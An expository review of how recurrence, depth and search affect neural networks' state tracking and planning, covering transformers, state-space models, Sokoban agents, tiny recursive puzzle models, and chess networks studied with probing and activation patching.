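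Merrill and Sabharwal later measured how fast the required depth grows. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements and recorded the furthest position at which a model was still at least 95% accurate. One series of models had a width of 512 (the number of entries in each position's vector) and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The best models closely fitted two formulas:

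layers = 4.8 · log2(length) − 15.8

length = 7.2 · log2(width) − 41.7

Adding about five layers doubles the number of rearrangements a model can follow, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven. The model with 24 layers and width 512 has about as many weights as the one with 6 layers and width 1,024, because doubling the width quadruples the weights in each layer. By these formulas, the deep model can follow about 310 rearrangements and the wide one about 30. If the formula for width held indefinitely, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the deep model.

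The trained model also handled nearly 20 times as many symbols as the best proven construction, which guarantees only 16 symbols for 24 layers. That is a large gain, even though the trained model made some mistakes and the construction makes none.

A list of chess moves can encode the cup game, so the game is less artificial than it looks. Merrill and colleagues give a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two black pieces while a white piece moves back and forth between two squares. A model therefore faces the same difficulty if it must determine where the pieces end up from only the starting and destination squares of each move. Ordinary chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

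### Networks that are recurrent only in form

Merrill and colleagues were mainly interested in state-space models, a family of sequence models designed to combine a running state with fast parallel training. S4 and Mamba are the best known. Their basic update is

h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

where the state h(t) is a list of numbers, and A(t) and B(t) are matrices. This has the form of a recurrent network. But the update only multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds something to it, with no nonlinear function in between. Starting from an empty state, three steps give

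h(3) = A(3)A(2)B(1)x(1) + A(3)B(2)x(2) + B(3)x(3)

The network can compute each term separately and add them, without first computing h(1) or h(2). It only needs a quick way to multiply the A matrices.

In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of a single matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor without mixing them. The product is then computed by multiplying ordinary numbers. Merrill and colleagues proved that circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product, so S4 and Mamba are in TC0, as transformers are. In the experiments, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences of rearrangements, but never more than the transformer did.

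These models cannot swap the contents of places 1 and 2 in an update, because a diagonal matrix cannot move numbers from one entry of the state to another. One remedy is to apply a nonlinear function after every update, which produces an ordinary recurrent network that must take its steps in order. Another is to let each input select a full matrix. These matrices can still be combined in pairs, as the cup rearrangements can, so the serial depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. A one-layer model of this second type learned the rearrangement task at every length tested.

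Full matrices require a lot of computation, so newer designs use matrices that require less but can still perform a swap. One family of models subtracts β times the state's component in some chosen direction. Setting β = 1 erases the component, and β = 2 reverses its sign, which is a reflection. Swapping two entries is also a reflection, because it reverses the sign of the difference between them and leaves everything else alone. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares several recurrent designs of equal depth, width and state size, trained on sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested on sequences of 512. Separate controls for erasing and writing made the updates much easier to learn, but accuracy on rearrangements of five objects was still low for every model. Being able to express a swap is evidently not enough for a model to learn a rule that holds at four times the training length.

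### Shortcuts and where they break

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks, using sequences of 100 symbols. A transformer that tracks 100 steps with so few layers is using what the paper calls a shortcut. On every task, including rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy in a single pass. The networks cannot have memorised a table of answers, because training used at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences. But the runs were erratic, and some networks lost accuracy as training went on.

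One task involves moving left and right along a short corridor with a wall at each end. The trained transformer contained attention heads that picked out the latest contact with each wall. After the most recent contact, the position is the wall's position plus the moves in one direction minus the moves in the other. The network can count those moves all at once, so it doesn't need to track the position one move at a time.

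Parity shows the weakness of such shortcuts most clearly. A transformer can count the 1s in the sequence and then look up whether the count is odd. In a million sequences of 100 fair coin flips, practically every count falls between 25 and 75, so training on them does not teach the network the right answer for 90. When the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell, mostly because of errors on counts that had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Changing how the network encodes positions helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate in both tests. Its rule has only two cases, flipping the state or leaving it alone, and both occur constantly in training.

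Li and colleagues found a similar limit for rearrangements. Their models, trained on sequences of 100 steps, were accurate up to about that length and then abruptly got worse. Models that only combined neighbouring stretches handled longer sequences better than those that first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Chance played a large part in which method a model learned. Sometimes two models learned different methods when only the order of their training examples differed.

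Writing out each state in the generation loop can remove the problem. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a transformer that wrote out the states and favoured recent tokens in its attention was as reliable as the LSTM on longer sequences. But the loop doesn't guarantee this. Huang and colleagues found that their models generalized to much longer problems on an addition-like task than on rearrangements, and they trace the difference to attention. The model has to find the relevant line of the problem in its context to take the next step. Many different rearrangements send the same object to the same place, so irrelevant lines look relevant and the model spreads its attention too thinly.

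### How much data each kind of network needs

Failure on unfamiliar lengths would matter less if training could cover every length. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data that takes, using more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by m, which is parity when m = 2. For each set-up, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost without error. They compared a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a state-space model with full matrices that depend on the input. By the usual formulas, the transformer and the LSTM each had about 4.7 million weights, excluding those that encode the symbols.

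The table gives the number of training sequences needed to learn parity on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols. The networks were trained with the final answer alone, a running answer beside each symbol, or the running answers written out after the whole input.

| Network | Final answer only | Running answer beside each symbol | Running answers written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 549 | 313 | 198 |
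| LSTM | 21 | 4 | 692 |
| State-space model with full matrices | 27 | 2 | 511 |

Only 2,044 such sequences exist, and the transformer needed more than a quarter of them to learn from final answers alone. With sequences of up to 20 symbols, it failed to learn from final answers, while the LSTM needed only 64 examples.

The ranking reverses in the last column. A recurrent network starts writing only after it has read the whole input, so it must reconstruct every running answer from a state of fixed size, while the transformer can look back at the input in its context. Training both networks on the same format would therefore favour one of them, so the fairest comparison may be between each network's best formats. For sums with m = 5 and up to 20 numbers, the LSTM needed 80 sequences with running answers beside the symbols, and the transformer needed about 1,700 with the answers written afterwards.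 With the LSTM's format, the transformer needed about two million.

The researchers also tested whether training on one length helps with another. They compared the data needed to train one model on all lengths up to 10 with the total needed to train a separate model for each length. For recurrent networks in the formats that suited them best, joint training needed much less data, which suggests that they reused one rule across lengths. For the transformer that wrote out its steps, joint training needed more than three times as much data as the separate models combined. It apparently learned a different solution for each length, and these solutions interfered with each other.

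These networks were small and started from random weights, so the figures are a poor guide to how many examples a large language model would need. Prior training on text can make a difference. Li and colleagues found that Pythia language models tended to learn the more robust pairwise method if they had already trained on text, and the odd-or-even method if they had not.

### Seeing a path and recognising an object

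State-tracking tasks suit recurrent networks because their input comes in order. Some visual tasks also seem to require a sequence of steps, even though the whole image is presented at once. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, tested this with a task called Pathfinder. Each image contains two curved, dashed paths, a clutter of shorter ones and two white circles. The network has to decide whether the circles lie at the ends of the same path. The researchers used separate sets of a million images for paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes.

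A single recurrent layer solved all three sets. At each step its units exchanged signals with their neighbours, so information could spread along a path. It needed 4 steps for paths of 6 dashes, 6 steps for 9 and 8 steps for 14. The researchers compared it with 15 feed-forward networks trained on the same images, with one to ten times as many weights. Those with one layer did no better than chance on the two longer path lengths. One with five layers and large filters came close to solving the longest. A standard image classifier with 152 layers solved it, using nearly 1,000 times as many weights as the recurrent layer, while versions with 18 and 50 layers failed. Some networks designed to label every pixel also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many weights. Extra layers could thus replace extra time steps, but they required many more weights.

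Pathfinder later became a test for sequence models, which read the pixels row by row. The basic version has 1,024 pixels and a harder one, Path-X, has about 16,000 (*State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, 2024). Early transformers failed on Path-X, and S4 solved it in 2021, although its recurrence can be reduced to a fixed number of steps. In *Never Train from Scratch* (2023), Amos, Berant and Gupta showed that ordinary transformers could match S4 on the test suite that includes both versions if they were first trained to fill in missing parts of the same data. Some of the early failures were therefore due to the training rather than the lack of recurrence.

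Recognising an object usually takes less time than tracing a path. According to studies reviewed in *Beyond core object recognition*, a single feed-forward sweep through the visual system is largely sufficient for objects that vary in position, size and angle, but partly hidden objects may require more. Kar et al. (2019) looked for harder cases by showing 1,320 images to people, two macaques and AlexNet, an eight-layer feed-forward network. They selected 266 "challenge" images that the primates recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control images that both recognised about equally well.

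Electrodes then recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The researchers determined when each object could first be identified from this activity as accurately as the monkeys identified it. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The cells began responding to both types equally early, so a late-arriving signal cannot explain the difference. The delay also appeared when the monkeys looked at the images without having to identify anything.

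AlexNet's internal activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in the early brain response but less than 20% in the later response. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the later response better, as did a four-layer recurrent network. The deeper networks also recognised some of the challenge images, and the monkeys' brains took even longer to process the ones these networks failed to recognise. These results would be expected if additional layers partly unroll the brain's recurrent loops.

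The delay is only indirect evidence of recurrence. Kar et al. also flashed a scrambled pattern immediately after each picture, which researchers believe interrupts recurrent processing. The pattern impaired recognition of the challenge images more than of the control images, except when the picture had been visible for 267 milliseconds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses more recent brain recordings from people, and also shows that recurrent activity alters the response to an image, first in early visual cortex and then in a region that responds to objects.

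Artificial networks may not need recurrence to recognize objects in difficult images. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people on objects that were hidden, cluttered or scrambled in 16 ways. Some of the feed-forward networks had extra layers to match the number of weights in the recurrent ones. Larger networks were more accurate, and recurrence made no apparent difference, even on the difficult images. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones were worse at reproducing which objects people confused with each other.

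### Learning to plan in Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a recurrent network to play by trial and error, without giving it a search algorithm or a model of the rules. Its three recurrent layers ran three times per move, and their state carried over to the next move. The network solved about 99% of ordinary levels it had not seen, more than the feed-forward networks in the comparison.

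The researchers then made the trained network wait for a few steps before its first move. It received the same picture at each step, yet its success rate on harder levels rose by several percentage points. A feed-forward network gains nothing from waiting, because the same picture always produces the same output.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network with 1.29 million weights. They found that in difficult positions it often walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute, even though each step carried a small penalty. It did this less when they gave it extra steps at the start.

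Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans inside such a network. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The predictions improved as the network ran for more steps. Since a probe can detect information that a network never uses, they also edited the state to represent a different route, and the network tended to follow the new one. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the benefit from waiting.

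*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a second study by Taufeeque's team, explains part of the mechanism. Some parts of the state mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network's weights extend these marks step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

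This goes beyond amortised planning because, although training taught the network how to plan, the network works out the route for a new level while it plays, revises it and benefits from more time. That is deliberation by the working definition in the first section, although none of its steps appear as text. The evidence comes from one game and one family of networks, and the design suits the game unusually well because each part of the state corresponds to a square on the board. Studies of chess networks have also found look-ahead within a single pass, but the number of layers limits how long it can continue.

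### Small recursive networks on puzzles

In 2025, very small recurrent networks outperformed some large language models on certain puzzles. Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* in June. It has 27 million weights and two recurrent modules, one of which updates more often than the other. An outer loop feeds the resulting state back in so the network can refine its answer several times. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of at most 7 million weights, called the Tiny Recursive Model.

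Both models trained on about 1,000 puzzles of each type, along with many altered copies. The puzzles were very hard Sudokus, mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* compares the percentage of puzzles each model solved with the percentage solved by a feed-forward network that answers directly. The Tiny Recursive Model's figures come from two variants, one for Sudoku and one for the other puzzles.

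| Network | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55% | 75% | 40% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 to 7 million | 87% | 85% | 45% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested variants of the network on Sudoku. With fewer repetitions, accuracy fell from 87% to 74%. A network with twice as many layers and half as many inner repetitions reached about 80%, so the extra layers did not fully make up for the lost repetitions. Accuracy fell furthest, to about 57%, when training adjusted the weights using only the last step of the recursion instead of a full cycle.

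The results on ARC are more controversial. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the larger model's components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only a few percentage points, whereas the outer loop made a large difference. But much of the loop's benefit came during training, where it helped the model learn better weights for a single attempt. A model trained with repeated refinement did far better than one trained without it, even when both had to answer without any refinement.

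*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (December 2025) raises similar doubts about the smaller model. The model reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step, and voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 percentage points. It also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and it trains on the test puzzles' worked examples. With a blank or random label, it solved no puzzles. So it had stored much of the information about each rule in its weights during training, rather than inferring the rule from the examples at test time.

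Another paper from December 2025, *Universal Reasoning Model*, attributes the gains on ARC mainly to recurrence and the strongly nonlinear parts of the network, and only slightly to elaborate designs such as the two modules. This is consistent with the ARC Prize Foundation's finding that the outer loop was necessary but the hierarchy was not.

Repetition clearly helps on Sudoku, but the network may not be reasoning towards the answer step by step. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026), Ren and Liu found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model could fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. On hard puzzles, its answer often barely improved for many steps and then suddenly became correct. They concluded that the model was in effect guessing, and that it could get stuck on a wrong answer. They raised its accuracy on the hard Sudokus from about 55% to 97% by varying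 the training data and giving the model several different starts on each puzzle.

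## Chess networks that play without search

Some of the strongest chess programs combine a feed-forward network with a separate search program. Researchers can switch off the search and let the network choose the moves alone, with its weights unchanged. This is a cleaner test than comparing two networks of different designs, where the effect of recurrence is hard to separate from the effect of training.

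*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) divides strong chess programs into three groups. Stockfish, like IBM's Deep Blue before it, searches through moves and replies, assuming that both sides play their best. DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, use a neural network to guide a different kind of search. Programs in the third group don't search and rely on a network's immediate assessment of the board.

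### How Monte Carlo tree search uses a network

AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates who will win from the current position. Researchers often call these outputs the policy network and the value network.

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position at a time. Each round, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. At every step it takes the move with the highest total of

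Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it tried most often.

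*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. Leela's BT4 network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a capture by a pawn 35.8%, so without search it misses the mate. Suppose that a search has tried the pawn's capture four times and nothing else. With c = 1, the second part of the formula is 0.358 × 2/5 = 0.14 for the pawn's capture and 0.288 × 2/1 = 0.58 for the queen's, so the search soon tries the queen's capture. Under the rules of chess this move wins the game, so its Q rises to the maximum and the search keeps returning to it.

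A search with 400 simulations runs the network up to 400 times, and earlier results determine which position it evaluates next. The network is still feed-forward. The loop and the state are in the surrounding program, which stores the search tree and updates it after every pass.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network could learn in training. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every distinct position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves from about 530 million positions, and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They released the data as ChessBench.

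Each label is an estimated chance of winning. Stockfish measures an advantage s in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted it with Lichess's formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·s))

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a win percentage of about 59%. The range from 0 to 100% was divided into 128 equal bins, and transformers were trained to predict the right bin from a position and a move. The largest had 270 million weights in 16 layers. To choose a move in a game, a program runs the network separately for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, without using the result of one run in another, and plays the move with the highest predicted score.

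The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move in the sequence was correct. Its rating in blitz (fast games) on Lichess was 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but 2299 when it played mainly against other programs.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this gap of almost 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the network sometimes failed to win from a winning position. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than humans do. The strong players who reviewed its games found that it usually lost to programs because of a single blunder. Even a short search should catch mistakes like the one it made in one game, when it took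 a pawn with its bishop and White replied with a pawn move that opened a line for the queen to capture the bishop.

The word "grandmaster" therefore needs some care. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games. Rating lists for chess programs use another scale, so 2895 can't be meaningfully compared with the ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, on one such list in April 2026.

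### Why a table of positions is not enough

The network could not have played this well by looking up positions it had already seen. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions also appeared in the training data. In ordinary test games the overlap was 14.7%, mostly from the first few moves, and almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. The training data also had about 57 labels for each of the network's weights, which leaves little room for storing the labels one by one.

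A small version of the network solved 83% of puzzles after training on distinct positions, but only 50% after training on positions at their natural frequency, with popular openings repeated many times.

A version with 9 million weights played much worse at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows before the game. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The rules for moving the pieces are nearly identical, so a program that searches could apply its method unchanged. Millidge expects this kind of weakness from amortised planning. The researchers did not report this test for the largest network, which might have done better.

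### The same network with search on and off

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They entered AlphaZero and Leela in three forms: the policy alone, the value alone, and the full program with 400 simulations per move. The table gives each player's tournament rating, with its puzzle accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Policy alone | Value alone | With search |
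|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. In the usual rating formula, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For Leela, 10^(−566/400) is about 0.038, so E = 1/1.038, or about 96%. Leela with search should therefore take about 96 points from 100 games against its own policy. For AlphaZero the figure is 98.

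The policy column is the strictest test of a single pass, because the network runs once and the program plays the move the network scores highest. In value play, the program makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search of depth 1. The program uses the rules of chess to generate the positions and then compares them, all outside the network. This outside work accounts for 126 of the 566 points that search adds to Leela's policy. The Stockfish-trained transformer is a borderline case because it receives a position and a proposed move instead of the position after the move, but it too needs an outside program to compare its scores.

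*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) confirms that using a value network to compare moves one step ahead beats playing from a policy alone. Part of the difference may come from the training labels. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on equal amounts of data, the one that learned only Stockfish's best move was about 250 rating points weaker than those that learned numerical scores. They suspect this was mainly because its labels left out the scores of all the other moves.

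A newer network plays better with a single pass per move than the Stockfish-trained transformer does with 30. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-weight transformer for Leela that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adapts its attention to the way pieces move. On a scale that fixes the Stockfish-trained transformer at 2299, the new network's policy reached 2374 with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. With value play, it reached 2466. Better networks have not made search redundant, though. The full Leela program, which does search, gained more than 100 points in strength when it used the new network.

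Sometimes a network's immediate judgement is better than a search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. Their largest network put the chance of a draw at 76% in one pass. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its side as winning easily, as it did for over 100 more moves, but the game was drawn. Fortresses are hard for search because ten moves without progress look much like slow progress, while a network can learn to recognise the pattern.

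### Mates that take more moves

Checkmate puzzles let researchers vary how far ahead a player has to look. A mate in five involves five moves by the winning side and four replies. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 20 trillion possible sequences, although a good search can ignore most of them.

Lin and colleagues tested only the policy of BT4, a 15-layer transformer, on 20,000 puzzles for each mate length up to four moves and 5,000 mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues later tested the same weights with each game's real history as input. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate, and limited the mate-in-five group to mates of exactly five moves.

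| Mate in | Lin and colleagues | Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% |

The results differ most for mates in five, probably because the puzzles and scoring differed. In both tests, accuracy falls with every extra move.

Some of this fall is inevitable, since a longer puzzle gives more chances to go wrong. A rough calculation can remove that effect. After the right first move in a mate in four, a mate in three remains. If that is about as hard as the other mates in three, dividing the accuracy on mates in four (77.2%) by the accuracy on mates in three (92.6%) gives the accuracy on the first move alone. By this method, the figures of Miłosz and colleagues imply first-move accuracies of 99%, 94%, 83% and 75% for mates in two to five. The first move itself therefore gets harder to find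 as the mate gets longer. A limit on how many moves a fixed number of layers can follow could explain this, but long mates may also be rarer in training or have less recognisable patterns.

Miłosz and colleagues examined 6,840 puzzle positions where BT4's top-ranked move was wrong, and found that it ranked the right move second in 71% of them. This helps explain why search adds so much strength. Instead of simply playing the top-ranked move, a search also examines the next few candidates and can find that one of them wins.

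The same researchers trained BT4 further by having it play itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mates in four had risen from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength had improved by at most 17 points. Training directly on puzzle solutions was much more effective for puzzles, raising overall accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it made the network 258 points weaker in complete games. A player solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, whereas most positions in a game contain no winning tactic. The fall in accuracy on longer mates is therefore evidence about how well the network calculates, but it is a poor guide to the network's strength over a whole game.

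### What the board does not record

A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues received only the current position, with almost no information about how the game had reached it, so it could not detect that a move would cause a repetition. The researchers added a check outside the network that changed a move's predicted chance of winning to 50% if the move would bring about the third occurrence. This stops the program from drawing a won game on the next move, but it cannot help the network avoid a line in which the opponent can force a repetition several moves later.

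The second problem came from the labels. Stockfish gives a forced mate as a number of moves, and the researchers had converted every such number to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same label. In one game the network passed over a mate in three and began a mate in five. Completing that mate would still have won, but the network had no record of it on the next move and might start a different one. It could keep switching until it blundered or the game was drawn.

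The remedy was to bring back search once the game was practically won. If the network gave its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's search confirmed this, the program played the one that Stockfish ranked highest. The Lichess ratings therefore do not purely measure play without search. Stockfish's help does not account for how the network reached those winning positions, but it did help turn them into wins.

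Leela's networks deal with repetition by taking extra input, which requires no recurrence. According to Monroe and Chalmers, they receive the current position, the previous seven, and a mark on each that shows whether it is a repetition. With only eight positions, the input does not show whether a move would lead back to a position from 20 moves earlier.

### Where the planning took place

These experiments show that one pass can reproduce much of what a search finds, in positions the network has never seen. The Stockfish-trained transformer was still 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, so that version should score about 91% against it. More careful labels might not close the gap, because giving Stockfish ten times as long per move did not improve the puzzle accuracy of a small network. The limit for that small network seems to lie in the network itself or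 its training.

Search produced the training labels for these networks, so they do not show that strong play can arise without any planning. This is also true of Leela's networks, which learn from self-play instead of from Stockfish. The data for the 2026 network came from games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions per move, and the policy learned to predict what share of that search went to each move. Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network guiding the search made almost no difference, and concluded that the strength of the search mattered far more.

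The ratings also don't show how the network finds its moves. It may have learned to judge positions very well without looking ahead, or it may work through a few continuations, with successive layers doing the steps of a small search. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8 and 81% with 16, and fell slightly with 32. More layers would help a network look ahead, but they would also help it recognise more complicated patterns, and either method could lead to the same move.

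## What happens inside a single pass

Researchers examine a chess network's internal activity to find out whether it recognises a good move or calculates it within a single pass. They can record every number that a layer produces and change any of those numbers while the network is running.

### Probing, patching and the logit lens

Probes, the simple classifiers also used on the Sokoban networks, show what information is present at one place in a network, but not whether the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, though the task needs no planning. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, so researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

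Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information at a particular place inside it. A researcher runs the network on two slightly different inputs, such as a chess position with and without a certain pawn. In a third run, on the original position, the researcher overwrites the activity at one place with the activity recorded there for the altered position, then lets the pass continue. If the output changes a lot, that place held information that mattered. The result depends on which alteration the researcher chose, and the method can miss information that the network stores in several places.

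The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger known as nostalgebraist, shows what answer a network would produce if it stopped at a middle layer. It feeds that layer's activity straight into the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. (Logits are the raw scores that the output stage turns into probabilities.) This shows how the answer changes from layer to layer, but not what computation changed it. A middle layer may also hold a useful result in a form that the output stage cannot decode.

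### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used probing and patching on a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They ran it once per position and used only its policy. This network also has one token per square, so researchers can examine the activity on one square at a time.

Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions that were more likely to. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that the main network got wrong, since there would be no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black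 pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count both sides' moves, so the rook's move is the third.

For patching, they looked for small changes to each position that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the last layers. Both results are expected, because the altered square is the only difference in the input, and the output stage scores a move from the activity on its starting square and its destination. In the middle layers, however, the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) also became important, even though no piece will reach that square until two moves after the first.

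Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 1.88 turns a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

The researchers also found how some of this information travels. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to about 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero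 had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. A "knight head" connects each square with the squares a knight could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, so the network could not use information about what the rook would do there. Blocking the heads that matched the piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces made little difference.

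A probe trained to predict the third move, given the destination of the first, reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These results fit together well, and two of the three kinds of evidence come from changing the network rather than just observing it. But the selected puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not test whether the network compares several lines.

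### Longer lines and several candidates

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer sequences of moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. Traces of the seventh move were weak, and Cruz puts the limit of the network's look-ahead at about that move.

The head in layer 12 also seemed to carry information back from the fifth move. It responded most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. This pattern can start at the first, third or fifth move, so the head has learned a more general rule than attending to the third move. But it mattered much less in other types of puzzle, where other heads were sometimes more important. Another head in the same layer played a larger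 part when the line did not end in checkmate.

Cruz then took 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves about equal probabilities. Disturbing the destination of the third move in one line often made the network favour the other line's first move. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the output stage makes the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the other.

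Lin and colleagues measured how separate such lines are in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained simpler components to imitate its layers and break its activity down into features, which tend to represent something recognisable, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. By switching off features, they found the 100 that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average. The overlap was under 2% when the network clearly favoured one move and about 14% when both moves used the same piece. Features for one move also strongly affected each other but had little effect on features for the other move.

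BT4 therefore assesses its candidate moves mostly in parallel, unlike a search program, which examines lines one after another. We should expect some separation between the moves, because the output stage reads each one from its own pair of squares.

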